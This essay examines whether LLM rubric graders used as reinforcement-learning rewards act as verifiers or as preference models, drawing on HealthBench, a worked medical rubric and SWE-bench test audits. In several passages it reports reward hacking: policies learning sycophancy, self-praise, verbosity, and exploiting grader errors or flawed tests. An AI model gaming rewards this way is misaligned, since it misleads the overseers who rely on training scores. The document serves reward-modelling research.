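# Are Rubric Graders Verifiers or Disguised Preference Models?

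## What are verifiers, preference models and rubric graders?

A rubric grader is a language model that decides which criteria in a written list, called a rubric, an answer meets. The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). AI developers first used rubrics to evaluate models on tasks with no answer key, such as medical advice. Since 2025, researchers have also used the grader's score as a reward in training. The score has to be more robust for this purpose than for evaluation, because the model being trained changes its behaviour to raise it.

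### Where a reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores, without giving it answers to copy. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, and some procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. An update then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so, and the process repeats over thousands of prompts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers per prompt and used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Because the policy receives only a number, training reinforces whatever raised that number, whether or not the designer intended it.

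The simplest reward comes from a program. For a math problem with a known answer, the program compares the policy's final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected output. A procedure like this is a verifier, because its verdict depends on whether a stated fact about the answer is true, not on whether anyone likes the answer. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe writes that such hard rules lower the risk of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. But most of what people ask a language model has no answer key, so verifiers of this kind can't cover it.

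Some verifiers are themselves language models, which makes them harder to distinguish from other graders. The technical report for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and a language model that checks answers in science and mathematics. In StepFun's tests over 450 training steps, this arrangement outperformed a standard answer-matching program by 2.0% on average. A language model that compares an answer with a known one is judging a narrow question of fact, but it can still make mistakes.

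Preference models cover far more ground. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, and from many such picks a model learns to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

and training adjusts the scores until the picks that raters actually made are as probable as possible. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only gaps matter: adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so there is no level of the score that means "correct". What the model learns is whatever in the text predicts the picks. If raters pick accurate answers, it learns some proxy for accuracy. If the same raters lean towards longer answers, it learns length as well,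 and nothing in the labels separates the two. Gunjal and colleagues list length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the things that preference models overfit.

### The rubric reward

A rubric grader sits somewhere between these two, and the dispute is about where. A rubric for one prompt has k criteria. Criterion j has a weight w_j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

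r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

which is the share of the available weight that the answer earned. In their experiments an "essential" criterion weighed 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. They also point out that the exact check is a special case: take a single criterion of weight 1 and let c_1 be a match against the known answer.

That is true as algebra, but the formula doesn't specify how c_j gets its value. In an exact check, a program computes it. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the grading. One rubric can also mix the two. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates "verifiable" criteria, where the grader extracts a value from the answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where it can only judge how much credit the answer deserves. When the developers train that grader, they check the extracted value for verifiable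 criteria and the predicted credit for fuzzy ones. In both cases they check against the median verdict of several stronger models, so the training target also depends on models' judgments.

Negative criteria, which describe something an answer should not do, need a separate rule because the formula above does not work properly if the denominator includes negative weights. A worked example is the clearest way to show why.

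### A worked score

The message and the first reply below are real. They come from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation platform, and appear in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). A patient writes 36 hours after the first stage of a root canal. The pain is back, the neck is swollen and tender, and the patient plans to fly the next day and go diving. The patient asks whether this needs immediate attention and whether the trip should go ahead.

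Reply A, from the platform, says that infected material has probably escaped around the root and that the trip need not be postponed, and it prescribes an antibiotic and painkillers with exact doses. Reply B, invented for illustration, only tells the patient to have the swelling examined today and to put off the flight and the dive until then. The rubric is also invented, but it is based on faults that clinicians confirmed in reply A.

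| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to see a dentist or doctor today about the swelling | +10 | not met | met |
| Advises against flying and diving until then | +7 | not met | met |
| Explains that infection around the root can cause this pain | +4 | met | not met |
| Names warning signs that call for emergency care | +4 | not met | not met |
| Gives an antibiotic dose without asking about allergies or other medicines | −8 | met | not met |

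The positive points add up to 25. Reply A earns 4 and loses 8, so it scores −4/25, or −0.16. Reply B earns 17 and scores 0.68. This follows the convention of HealthBench, the medical benchmark described below, in which meeting a negative criterion subtracts points and only positive points count toward the denominator. If the −8 were also included, the denominator would be 17, and reply B would get a perfect score despite missing two criteria.

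Gunjal and colleagues instead reword the negative criterion as something good to do, here "gives no antibiotic dose without asking about allergies", and give it a positive weight. The total becomes 33, and the replies score 0.12 and 0.76. An empty reply now earns 0.24 for avoiding the harm. For a given prompt, the two conventions differ only by a shift and a change of scale, and GRPO's normalization removes both. The policy therefore learns the same thing, as long as the rewording doesn't change the grader's verdict.

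*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, clips every score to between 0 and 1. Reply A then scores the same as an empty reply, so the reward no longer favors silence over a dangerous prescription. Accounts of HealthBench's own rule differ. The pseudocode in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) clips each conversation's score, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* describes a rule that lets single scores go below zero and clips only the mean. The choice matters little for a benchmark average, but in a training reward it determines whether bad answers score differently from worse ones.

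Suppose the grader marks the first criterion as met in reply A because the reply discusses the infection at length and sounds like a doctor. This is wrong credit, a criterion marked as met that a better judge would mark as not met. That one verdict raises reply A's reward from −0.16 to 0.24. Reply A also claims that such flare-ups may happen in half of patients, which the clinicians' review marked as unsupported. No criterion in the rubric mentions this claim, so even a flawless grader would let it pass. This is a specification gap, the difference between meeting every criterion and giving a good answer.

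### Separate verdicts or a single rating

The example assumed that the grader gives a verdict on each criterion and that a formula adds up the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tested implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. People call both methods rubric rewards, but they differ in how well someone can check the grader's work. With separate verdicts, anyone can see that the grader credited reply A with urgent advice and look for that advice in the reply. From a single rating of 6, no one can tell whether the grader checked every line of the rubric or formed an impression of the answer with the rubric in the background. The single rating still gave Gunjal and colleagues their best overall training results, so developers won't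 necessarily prefer the method that is easier to audit.

Rubric graders also differ in how separately they judge each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch put each criterion to the grader in its own call, so that a good impression on one point is less likely to influence the next, and let the grader reply that it cannot assess a criterion. The older alternatives are to have a model compare two answers or give one answer an overall score without a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that yes-or-no verdicts remove a weakness of each, since the grader no longer has to compare answers or keep a numerical scale consistent. The study set out to test whether such verdicts also remove a model's known favouritism towards its own writing.

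### How OpenAI built HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric graders comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. The conversations range from a single message to several turns, and each ends with a user message that the model under test has to answer. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, found that 85% of the conversations are in English and that most are synthetic. They consider the mix of topics closer to what the public asks about than to what doctors see, because allergy and dehydration are the two most common conditions.

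Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth from −10 to +10 points. The conversations fall under seven themes, such as emergency referrals, context seeking and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. OpenAI also defined a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations and a "Consensus" subset of 3,671. The Consensus subset is built around 34 criteria that recur across conversations and that physicians validated together.

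GPT-4.1, a language model, does the grading. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* prints in full a re-implementation that uses GPT-4. In that version, the grader receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns a brief reason with a verdict of true or false. OpenAI compared its own grader with physicians on the consensus criteria and reported that the two agreed about as well as physicians agree with one another.

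Rubric criteria vary a good deal in how factual they are. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, describe a case in which a patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. One criterion gives 10 points if the answer tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, which a reader with no medical training could check. A criterion in another of their cases gives 5 points for "appropriate hedging" in uncertain areas. To apply it, the grader has to know what is uncertain and how much hedging is appropriate.

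In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used three language models to classify the wording of the consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and 70.3% were normative by majority vote. The models' classifications agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough, but it still counts against describing these rubrics as lists of facts. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* is more reassuring. Its two physician reviewers went through 200 consensus cases and kept only criteria with a clinically meaningful pass-or-fail boundary, discarding matters of style such as conciseness. Only 8 cases lost all their criteria. Most rubrics therefore seem to contain at least one criterion that a doctor would regard as checkable, along with others that call for judgement.

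### From written principles to prompt-specific rubrics

Developers were rewarding models by written standards before HealthBench. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model chose between answers according to a short list of principles, and a preference model then learned from those choices. For its rule-based rewards of 2024, OpenAI broke a safety policy down into small statements about a reply, such as that a refusal contains an apology, and had a model judge each one. Wolfe explains that such methods are appealing for safety work because rules change often and editing a list costs less than collecting preferences again.

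Those lists applied to whole classes of prompts. In 2025, researchers started writing a new rubric for every prompt and training on it in fields such as medicine and science. Few teams can pay physicians to write that many rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for about 20,000 medical prompts, averaging 7.5 criteria each, from reference answers that the team accepted as correct. *Health-SCORE* (2026) went partway back towards general rules. It grouped similar HealthBench criteria within a single theme and condensed them into 29 reusable ones. So "expert criteria" often means criteria that a model derived from an expert's writing, and sometimes from another model's.

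Wolfe calls rubric-based training one of the most popular topics in AI research, but popularity among researchers is weak evidence of how developers train their main products. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a different approach. For tasks without an exact check, StepFun used a preference model that reasons before estimating how likely an answer is to beat a fixed reference. Answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get zero, which works much like negative criteria in a rubric but is applied to a preference score. One developer's report can't show how common either practice is, but it is a reason not to assume that rubric rewards have become the industry standard.

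### Two views of the rubric grader

People who regard rubric graders as verifiers think the difficult judgment is made when the rubric is written. An expert or a reference answer determines what a good reply to the patient with the swollen neck must contain, and the grader only has to check whether the reply contains it, such as whether it tells the patient to be seen today. Gunjal and colleagues describe rubric training as turning criteria into "structured verifiers" whose scores serve as denser rewards than a single right-or-wrong signal. Chen and colleagues go further and make verifiability part of the definition of a rubric. They say that for the finest-grained kind, the grader answers "whether" rather than "how much". If they are right, the rubric would supply the expertise and the grader would only need to read well, so a modest grader could supervise a policy with more medical knowledge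 than its own.

The opposing view focuses on the grader, because every c_j is a language model's opinion. Wolfe notes that models asked to judge answers tend to favour longer answers and their own output, and struggle to evaluate answers to questions they could not solve themselves. If one large question is split into ten small ones, these problems can affect all ten judgments. Rao and Callison-Burch take a similar view. They assume that rubric tasks are non-verifiable and write that rubrics "structure evaluation but do not eliminate these failures", which include inconsistency between runs and the blending of one criterion into another.

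On this view, the criteria are suspect too. Some methods derive them by contrasting answers that raters chose with answers they rejected, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that such criteria can reflect the quirks of those choices. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric, a second applies it to two answers, and training rewards both for predicting which answer the rater preferred. This system is a preference model with a rubric as an intermediate step.

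Rubric graders are not necessarily all preference models. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a rubric writer by reinforcement learning and found that it became better at predicting preferences while its rubrics became less faithful to the task. Faithfulness and agreement with raters must therefore be different quantities, which counts against the view that a rubric grader can only be a preference model. The result doesn't support the view that rubric graders are verifiers either, because the rubric format did not stop the drift.

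## What would show that a grader checks rather than approves?

Using a rubric doesn't show that a grader checks rather than approves, because both an exact check and a preference model can be written as rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact check is a rubric with a single criterion. A preference model can also be written as a single criterion of weight 1, "this is a good answer", with c_1 equal to 1 whenever the preference score is above some cutoff. The cutoff discards differences between scores, but Gunjal and colleagues also allow criteria with values between 0 and 1, so c_1 can instead be the preference score rescaled to that range. The rubric reward then ranks every answer exactly as the preference model does.

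Nobody writes that rubric quite so bluntly, but some come close. Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on the same four criteria for every prompt, as a comparison for their prompt-specific rubrics. One criterion requires that the response be "genuinely helpful for their situation". A model can apply this only by forming an opinion of the answer, and marking the criterion met or not met just hides that opinion. More criteria of this kind wouldn't help, because averaging them would only combine several opinions.

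The terms researchers use also don't show whether a grader checks or approves. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) calls the grading model a "verifier" but calls the procedure it belongs to "rubric-based preference evaluation". *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes rubric rewards as a way of turning a fuzzy preference target into a number. *Open Rubric System* uses general guidelines written in plain, editable text, but fits them to predict human preferences by testing different wordings on about 2,000 pairs of answers and keeping the versions that agree most often with human picks.

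### Five properties of a check

A case from the medical training data of Gunjal and colleagues provides a concrete test. A 65 kg patient has severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acidic), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection is risky, and one criterion requires that recommendation.

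A check needs an independent criterion, meaning one whose answer doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the reply. A doctor who finds the reply rude and a patient who finds it soothing should still agree on whether it recommends about 150 mEq. They could disagree over whether 170 counts as "about 150", but not over whether 780 does.

Agreement alone doesn't show that a grader's verdicts are independent of preference. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists "objective truth" among the properties of tasks that are easy to verify, and explains it as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are. But people also agree about things they all happen to like. Repeatability doesn't show independence either. In tests for *Rubricon* (2026), verdicts from the language model GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but a grader that simply rewarded long replies could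 be just as consistent.

The next test, for sensitivity, changes the dose in a reply from 150 to 780 and leaves every other word alone. A grader that checks the dose must change its verdict from met to not met. If it still marks the criterion as met, its verdict came from something else, perhaps the neat working or the confident tone.

Invariance is the converse. Keep the dose and make the reply warmer, twice as long, or apparently written by a professor, and the verdict has to stay as it was. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give both conditions a formal version. They divide the attributes of an answer A to a question Q into causal ones, C(A), such as factuality, and spurious ones, such as length. They then assume that the true reward is

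R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))

so once the question and the causal attributes are fixed, the spurious ones make no difference. To push a preference model towards this, they trained it on two sorts of artificial pair. For one sort, a language model rewrote an answer to make a single causal attribute better or worse, and the label recorded which version was better. For the other, they attached two answers to an unrelated question, where neither had any merit, and labelled the pair a tie. The resulting model was up to 5.4% more accurate on average than standard ones on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

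A preference model can therefore acquire some sensitivity and some invariance, but the conditions are stricter for a single criterion. Srivastava and colleagues count relevance and factuality as causal because they want to measure overall quality. For the dose criterion, only the recommended dose is causal, and the reply's other merits are as irrelevant as its length. A grader that credits the dose because the explanation of acidosis is excellent has responded to real quality without checking the dose.

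A grader used in training must also be stable, meaning that its errors don't grow when a policy learns from its scores. Suppose the grader wrongly credits replies that calculate 780 mEq and then advise giving "a cautious part of this first" without saying how much. An untrained policy rarely writes such replies, so a test on ordinary answers would barely detect the error, but training would reward them and make them more common. Exact checks can be unstable too, but the flaws a policy learns to exploit help show whether a grader checks or approves. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained on programmatic checks mostly game explicit rules, whereas rubric training leads to sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity. Praising its own answer helps a policy only if the grader gives credit for praise.

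The remaining property, sufficiency, applies to the rubric as a whole. A rubric is sufficient if every answer that earns full marks is good. An answer could meet all seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric and still recommend a drug that would harm the patient, because no criterion covers other drugs.

### Application errors and specification gaps

An application error is a mistake in deciding whether an answer meets a criterion, while a specification gap is a flaw in the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For application errors, they kept the answers, rubrics and scoring formula fixed and replaced the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models, so any change in the reward had to come from the verdicts. For specification gaps, they had strong models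 compare two answers with the rubric and again without it. If the models prefer a different answer without the rubric, the rubric has probably left something out.

Application errors violate sensitivity or invariance, and also stability if the policy learns to provoke them. A specification gap violates only sufficiency, because every verdict may still be correct. If a criterion lacks independence, the concept of an application error doesn't apply to it. For example, when no fact settles whether a reply is "genuinely helpful", a grader can't be mistaken about it and can only disagree with other raters, which is how a preference model goes wrong.

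Both measurements involve opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel of stronger models a reference, not ground truth, and accept that it may share faults with the graders under study. The comparison without a rubric relies on an overall judgment of which answer is better. Opinion is hard to avoid here, because testing whether full marks were deserved requires some view of what a good answer is.

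Application errors also needn't come from approval bias. A grader that finds one half of a two-part requirement and credits the whole may have read carelessly. Whether it makes this mistake more often for confident replies is a separate question. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested verdicts on the work of research and coding agents and found substantial noise even in advanced models. Weaker models' verdicts on the same work were highly sensitive to variations in the grading prompt. Majority voting helped consistently, with diminishing returns. Voting cancels out random errors but not a bias that all the votes share, so the errors that remain are the ones to examine for approval bias.

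Filling gaps in a rubric can make it harder to apply correctly, and making it easier to apply can leave more gaps. Adding "contains no medically incorrect statements" to the bicarbonate rubric would cover the harmful drug, but the grader would then have to know pharmacology. Gunjal and colleagues instead told their rubric-writing model to make each item so explicit that a non-expert reader doesn't need to infer anything or look anything up. This keeps application errors down, but the rubric misses whatever its writer didn't foresee.

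### Four kinds of criterion

How hard a criterion is to apply depends on what the grader needs besides the answer. Some criteria only require a stated item to be present, so the grader just has to read the answer. Others require a claim to match a reference answer, so the grader has to recognise when two wordings mean the same thing. Some require a claim to be true but don't supply the facts, so the grader must already know them. Others require a quality, such as being "appropriately cautious", without defining it, so the grader has to decide what meets the criterion.

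Researchers have divided criteria in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* separates verifiable criteria from fuzzy ones, and counts judging whether an answer means the same as a reference as fuzzy. For verifiable criteria, it requires that the value a program checks come from the answer, not from the extracting model's own judgment. Otherwise the model could extract the word "correct" and the program would compare "correct" with "correct". Chen and colleagues sort criteria by whether they come from the task, the observed behaviour of models, or outside knowledge such as professional standards. Origin doesn't determine what the grader needs, because a criterion based on a statute can either quote the relevant rule or rely on the grader to know it.

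Mahmoud and colleagues' scheme is the closest to the four kinds. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria that give credit for including something carried about 90% of the weight. The table classifies five of their examples and the bicarbonate criterion, all slightly reworded.

| Criterion | Kind | What the grader needs besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
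| Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting | Item present | Nothing |
| Lists at least three symptoms of a given disease | Item present or claim true | Knowledge of the disease, if wrong symptoms don't count |
| Recommends about 150 mEq of bicarbonate over four hours | Match with a reference | The accepted dose |
| Does not fabricate any eligibility criteria | Claim true | The real eligibility rules |
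| Contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions | Claim true | Medical knowledge, except for the contradictions |
| Uses clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand | Quality judged | A standard of clarity |

The symptoms criterion is hard to classify because it can be read two ways. Suppose a reply lists fever, headache and a rash, and the disease doesn't cause a rash. The reply passes if the criterion only requires three items presented as symptoms, but fails if all three must be real symptoms of the disease. Mahmoud and colleagues classify the criterion as a matter of presence, which is the first reading, but a physician would surely want real symptoms. A grader that has no information about the disease will apply the first reading anyway, because it can't distinguish a real symptom from a plausible one. The rubric's author can solve this by listing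 the acceptable symptoms, so that the grader only has to match the reply against the list.

Eligibility works the same way. A grader that has the official rules can compare the reply with them line by line, but without them it can judge only whether the reply is plausible, and a competent fabrication is. A grader is therefore most likely to approve while appearing to check when the criterion is about truth, because the verdict looks like a factual finding and nothing in the answer would reveal that it was wrong.

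Clear language is partly a matter of fact, because lay readers could read the reply and answer questions about it. A grader that marks the reply as clear is predicting the result of that test, which nobody has run. "Appropriately cautious" is harder to check. Two doctors may agree on every fact about a patient and still disagree about how many needless hospital visits are worth one emergency caught in time. They disagree about values, so no further fact about the reply would settle it.

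A grader may not check even a criterion with an obvious answer. According to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, graders often judge answers by reading alone, although instructions can include mechanical constraints such as word limits. A program would count the words, but a model that judges the length by reading the reply is estimating.

A criterion can also be easy to check but of little value. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks about the solubility of boric acid and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most must come from the question and the model that wrote the rubric. One gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers could modify solubility. A policy can earn those points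 by discussing immulcifiers confidently, and a grader that awards them has applied the criterion as written.

### Exact checks fail too

Someone who doubts the distinction could reply that unit tests, the standard example of a verifier, also give wrong results. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports, provides good evidence of this. A model changes the code without seeing the tests and solves the problem only if every test passes. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

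OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% rate applies only to those problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, and there may be more among the problems outside the audit. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, the original change for a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

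The tests correctly found that the rejected fixes lacked the function `get_annotation`, but they should not have required it. In the terms used here, this is a specification gap that makes good answers lose marks. Unit tests also sometimes pass incomplete work, which breaks sufficiency. After the audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the label engineers chose most often was that the tests covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

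If these tests were used as training rewards, those that reject correct fixes would withhold reward from good work, while those that accept incomplete fixes would teach the policy to write them. The over-strict tests could also reward a model for remembering details that the problem description does not require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter required by the tests but not by the description.

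The objection shows that sufficiency can't be what separates verifiers from preference models, because many unit tests wouldn't be verifiers if full marks had to guarantee a good answer. It is much weaker against independence, sensitivity and invariance. Unit tests have application errors too, since some pass or fail depending on the operating system or the Python version, but a friendlier comment in the code doesn't turn a failure into a pass. The engineers could also trace many faults to particular lines of test code, whereas a preference score has no such lines to inspect. A reader can find a bad criterion by reading the rubric, but has to grade the answer again to find a bad verdict.

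### Kind or degree?

Whether a reply recommends 150 mEq and how much raters would like it are different kinds of question, and collecting more ratings doesn't turn the second into the first. *Open Rubric System* checks each reply separately for properties such as word count or a match with a known answer, and these checks give fixed results. For subjective qualities, its grader compares two replies on each criterion and rates the difference from −2 to 2, so it never has to determine whether a reply meets a standard.

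Graders differ in the degree to which they check rather than approve. Sensitivity and invariance are frequencies, and both can be higher on one criterion than on another. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* describes a range from near-certain decisions about format and length to much less reliable ones about tone and helpfulness. The training method of Srivastava and colleagues moves a preference model some way towards checking, and a rubric grader that applies its criteria loosely can drift towards approving. Calling a model a verifier therefore makes little sense without naming the criteria it applies and the answers it applies them to.

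Under GRPO, a grader's judgment of quality can determine the whole training signal for a prompt even when 90% of the reward's weight rests on checkable criteria, so the weights can be a poor measure of how far a reward acts as a verifier. Suppose that all 16 answers to a prompt meet every checkable criterion, and that the grader also passes half of them on the one criterion of judged quality, which carries the remaining 10%. The rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into +1 and −1, the same values they would have if the judgment of quality were the whole reward.

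## Do separate criteria give a better training reward than one overall score?

If a rubric grader really checks answers, a reward built from separate criteria should train a better model than the same grader's overall score. Gunjal and colleagues ran the best-known test of this. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. In the simplest version of the reward, GPT-4o-mini was given only the prompt and the answer, which it rated from 1 to 10. In other versions, it was also given a reference answer or a rubric.

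The best version, in which GPT-4o-mini saw the rubric and gave one rating, beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. These are relative gains, so if the plain rating produced a model that got 35% of the multiple-choice questions right, a 7% gain would mean about 37.5%. The four general criteria that Gunjal and colleagues applied to every prompt did worse than prompt-specific rubrics, so giving the grader just any list of criteria isn't enough.

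One weakness of the HealthBench figure is that GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and evaluation. If a policy learned to earn credit that GPT-4o-mini gives by mistake, GPT-4o-mini would make the same mistake in the evaluation, and the higher score would look like progress. Later experiments with GPT-4o-mini as a training grader examined this risk directly. The policy trained on plain ratings could also have learned to earn mistaken credit, but HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, which favours a policy trained on rubrics.

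A small experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch suggests how much the measured gain from training can depend on the grader. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following rubrics with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, and its average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. The answers had also changed, so the grader may not explain the whole difference.

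The multiple-choice result doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's grading. A program compares the chosen option with the answer key, and the study uses a larger model, GPT-4o, only when the program can't find an answer. The gain is modest, but it is the study's best evidence that rubric training improved something other than the scores GPT-4o-mini gives.

### How much comes from the reference answer?

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the resulting scores.

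| What the grader saw besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer to the plain rating gains 7.8 points, and using a rubric written without a reference gains 8.1. A rubric based on a reference gains 12.0, which is less than the sum of the two separate gains, so their benefits must partly overlap. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. One setup seems to be repeated in two of their comparisons, scoring 35.9% in one and 37.2% in the other. Gaps of about a point may therefore be noise, including the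 apparent advantage of model-written rubrics over the physicians' own.

The reference-free rubrics are harder to reconcile with the verifier view, which holds that the rubric supplies expertise the grader lacks. When Gunjal and colleagues had various models write rubrics without a reference, the trained policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Even rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%. A model that small is unlikely to contribute much medical knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacks. Its rubrics probably helped by listing what an answer ought to cover, so that the grader checked for those things instead of forming a general impression. The further gain from basing a rubric on a reference answer is better evidence that outside expertise improves the reward.

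Reference answers were also more useful for grading than as examples to imitate. A model trained to imitate the expert answers directly scored only 20.4%, below even the model trained with the plain rating.

One reason to turn a reference into a list is that graders are bad at noticing what an answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this without any training by asking a grader whether a reference answer fully, partly or not at all supported a given answer. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, Zhang made incomplete answers by keeping only half the parts. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these as incomplete when it split the answer into claims and checked each one against the reference, about 47% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 87% when it split the reference into claims and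 looked for each one in the answer.

Writing a rubric from a reference answer is much like splitting the reference into parts, which may be why it works better than showing the grader the whole reference. The test favours this method because half of the reference was missing by design and the grader only had to find the gaps. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it whole. Separate checks therefore help most when they match the kind of fault the grader has to find.

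### Why did one rating beat separate verdicts?

Every score in the HealthBench table, including those in the rubric rows, comes from a single overall rating. The table therefore shows the value of giving the grader a rubric, but not of judging each criterion separately. In the direct comparison, the single rating beat the weighted sum of separate verdicts. This counts against the verifier view, because the method that most resembles checking should have won.

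There is a theoretical case for separate verdicts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) considers a grader that compares two answers. Suppose that the answers differ by Δ_m on criterion m, that this criterion has a share α_m in the overall judgment, and that Z_m is the combined effect of all the other criteria. The probability that the grader prefers the first answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(α_m Δ_m + Z_m))

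where β measures how closely the grader's choice follows the real difference. The Fisher information, a measure of how precisely one choice reveals Δ_m, is β² α_m² p(1 − p). If the grader compares the answers on criterion m alone, α_m is 1 and Z_m disappears. With K equally weighted criteria, α_m is 1/K, so an overall choice carries on the order of 1/K² as much information about each criterion. For ten criteria, that is about a hundredth.

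Standard rubric training gives the policy only the total, so the policy can't directly use information about which criterion an answer failed. If the grader's errors are independent, we learn roughly as much about the total from ten overall choices as from one choice on each of ten criteria. In that case, separate verdicts make the reward easier to audit but no more accurate for the same number of choices. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues for separate verdicts because independent errors on different criteria average out, but notes that systematic or correlated errors do not.

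Another possible explanation is that the verdicts on each criterion were correct but the weighted sum combined them badly. Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights by hand and say that fixed sums may be brittle. In the rubric for the patient with the swollen neck, for example, a reply that fails to recommend urgent care loses 10 points but can earn 8 by explaining the infection and listing warning signs. A grader that gives one overall rating can score the reply low for the missing advice, regardless of what else it includes.

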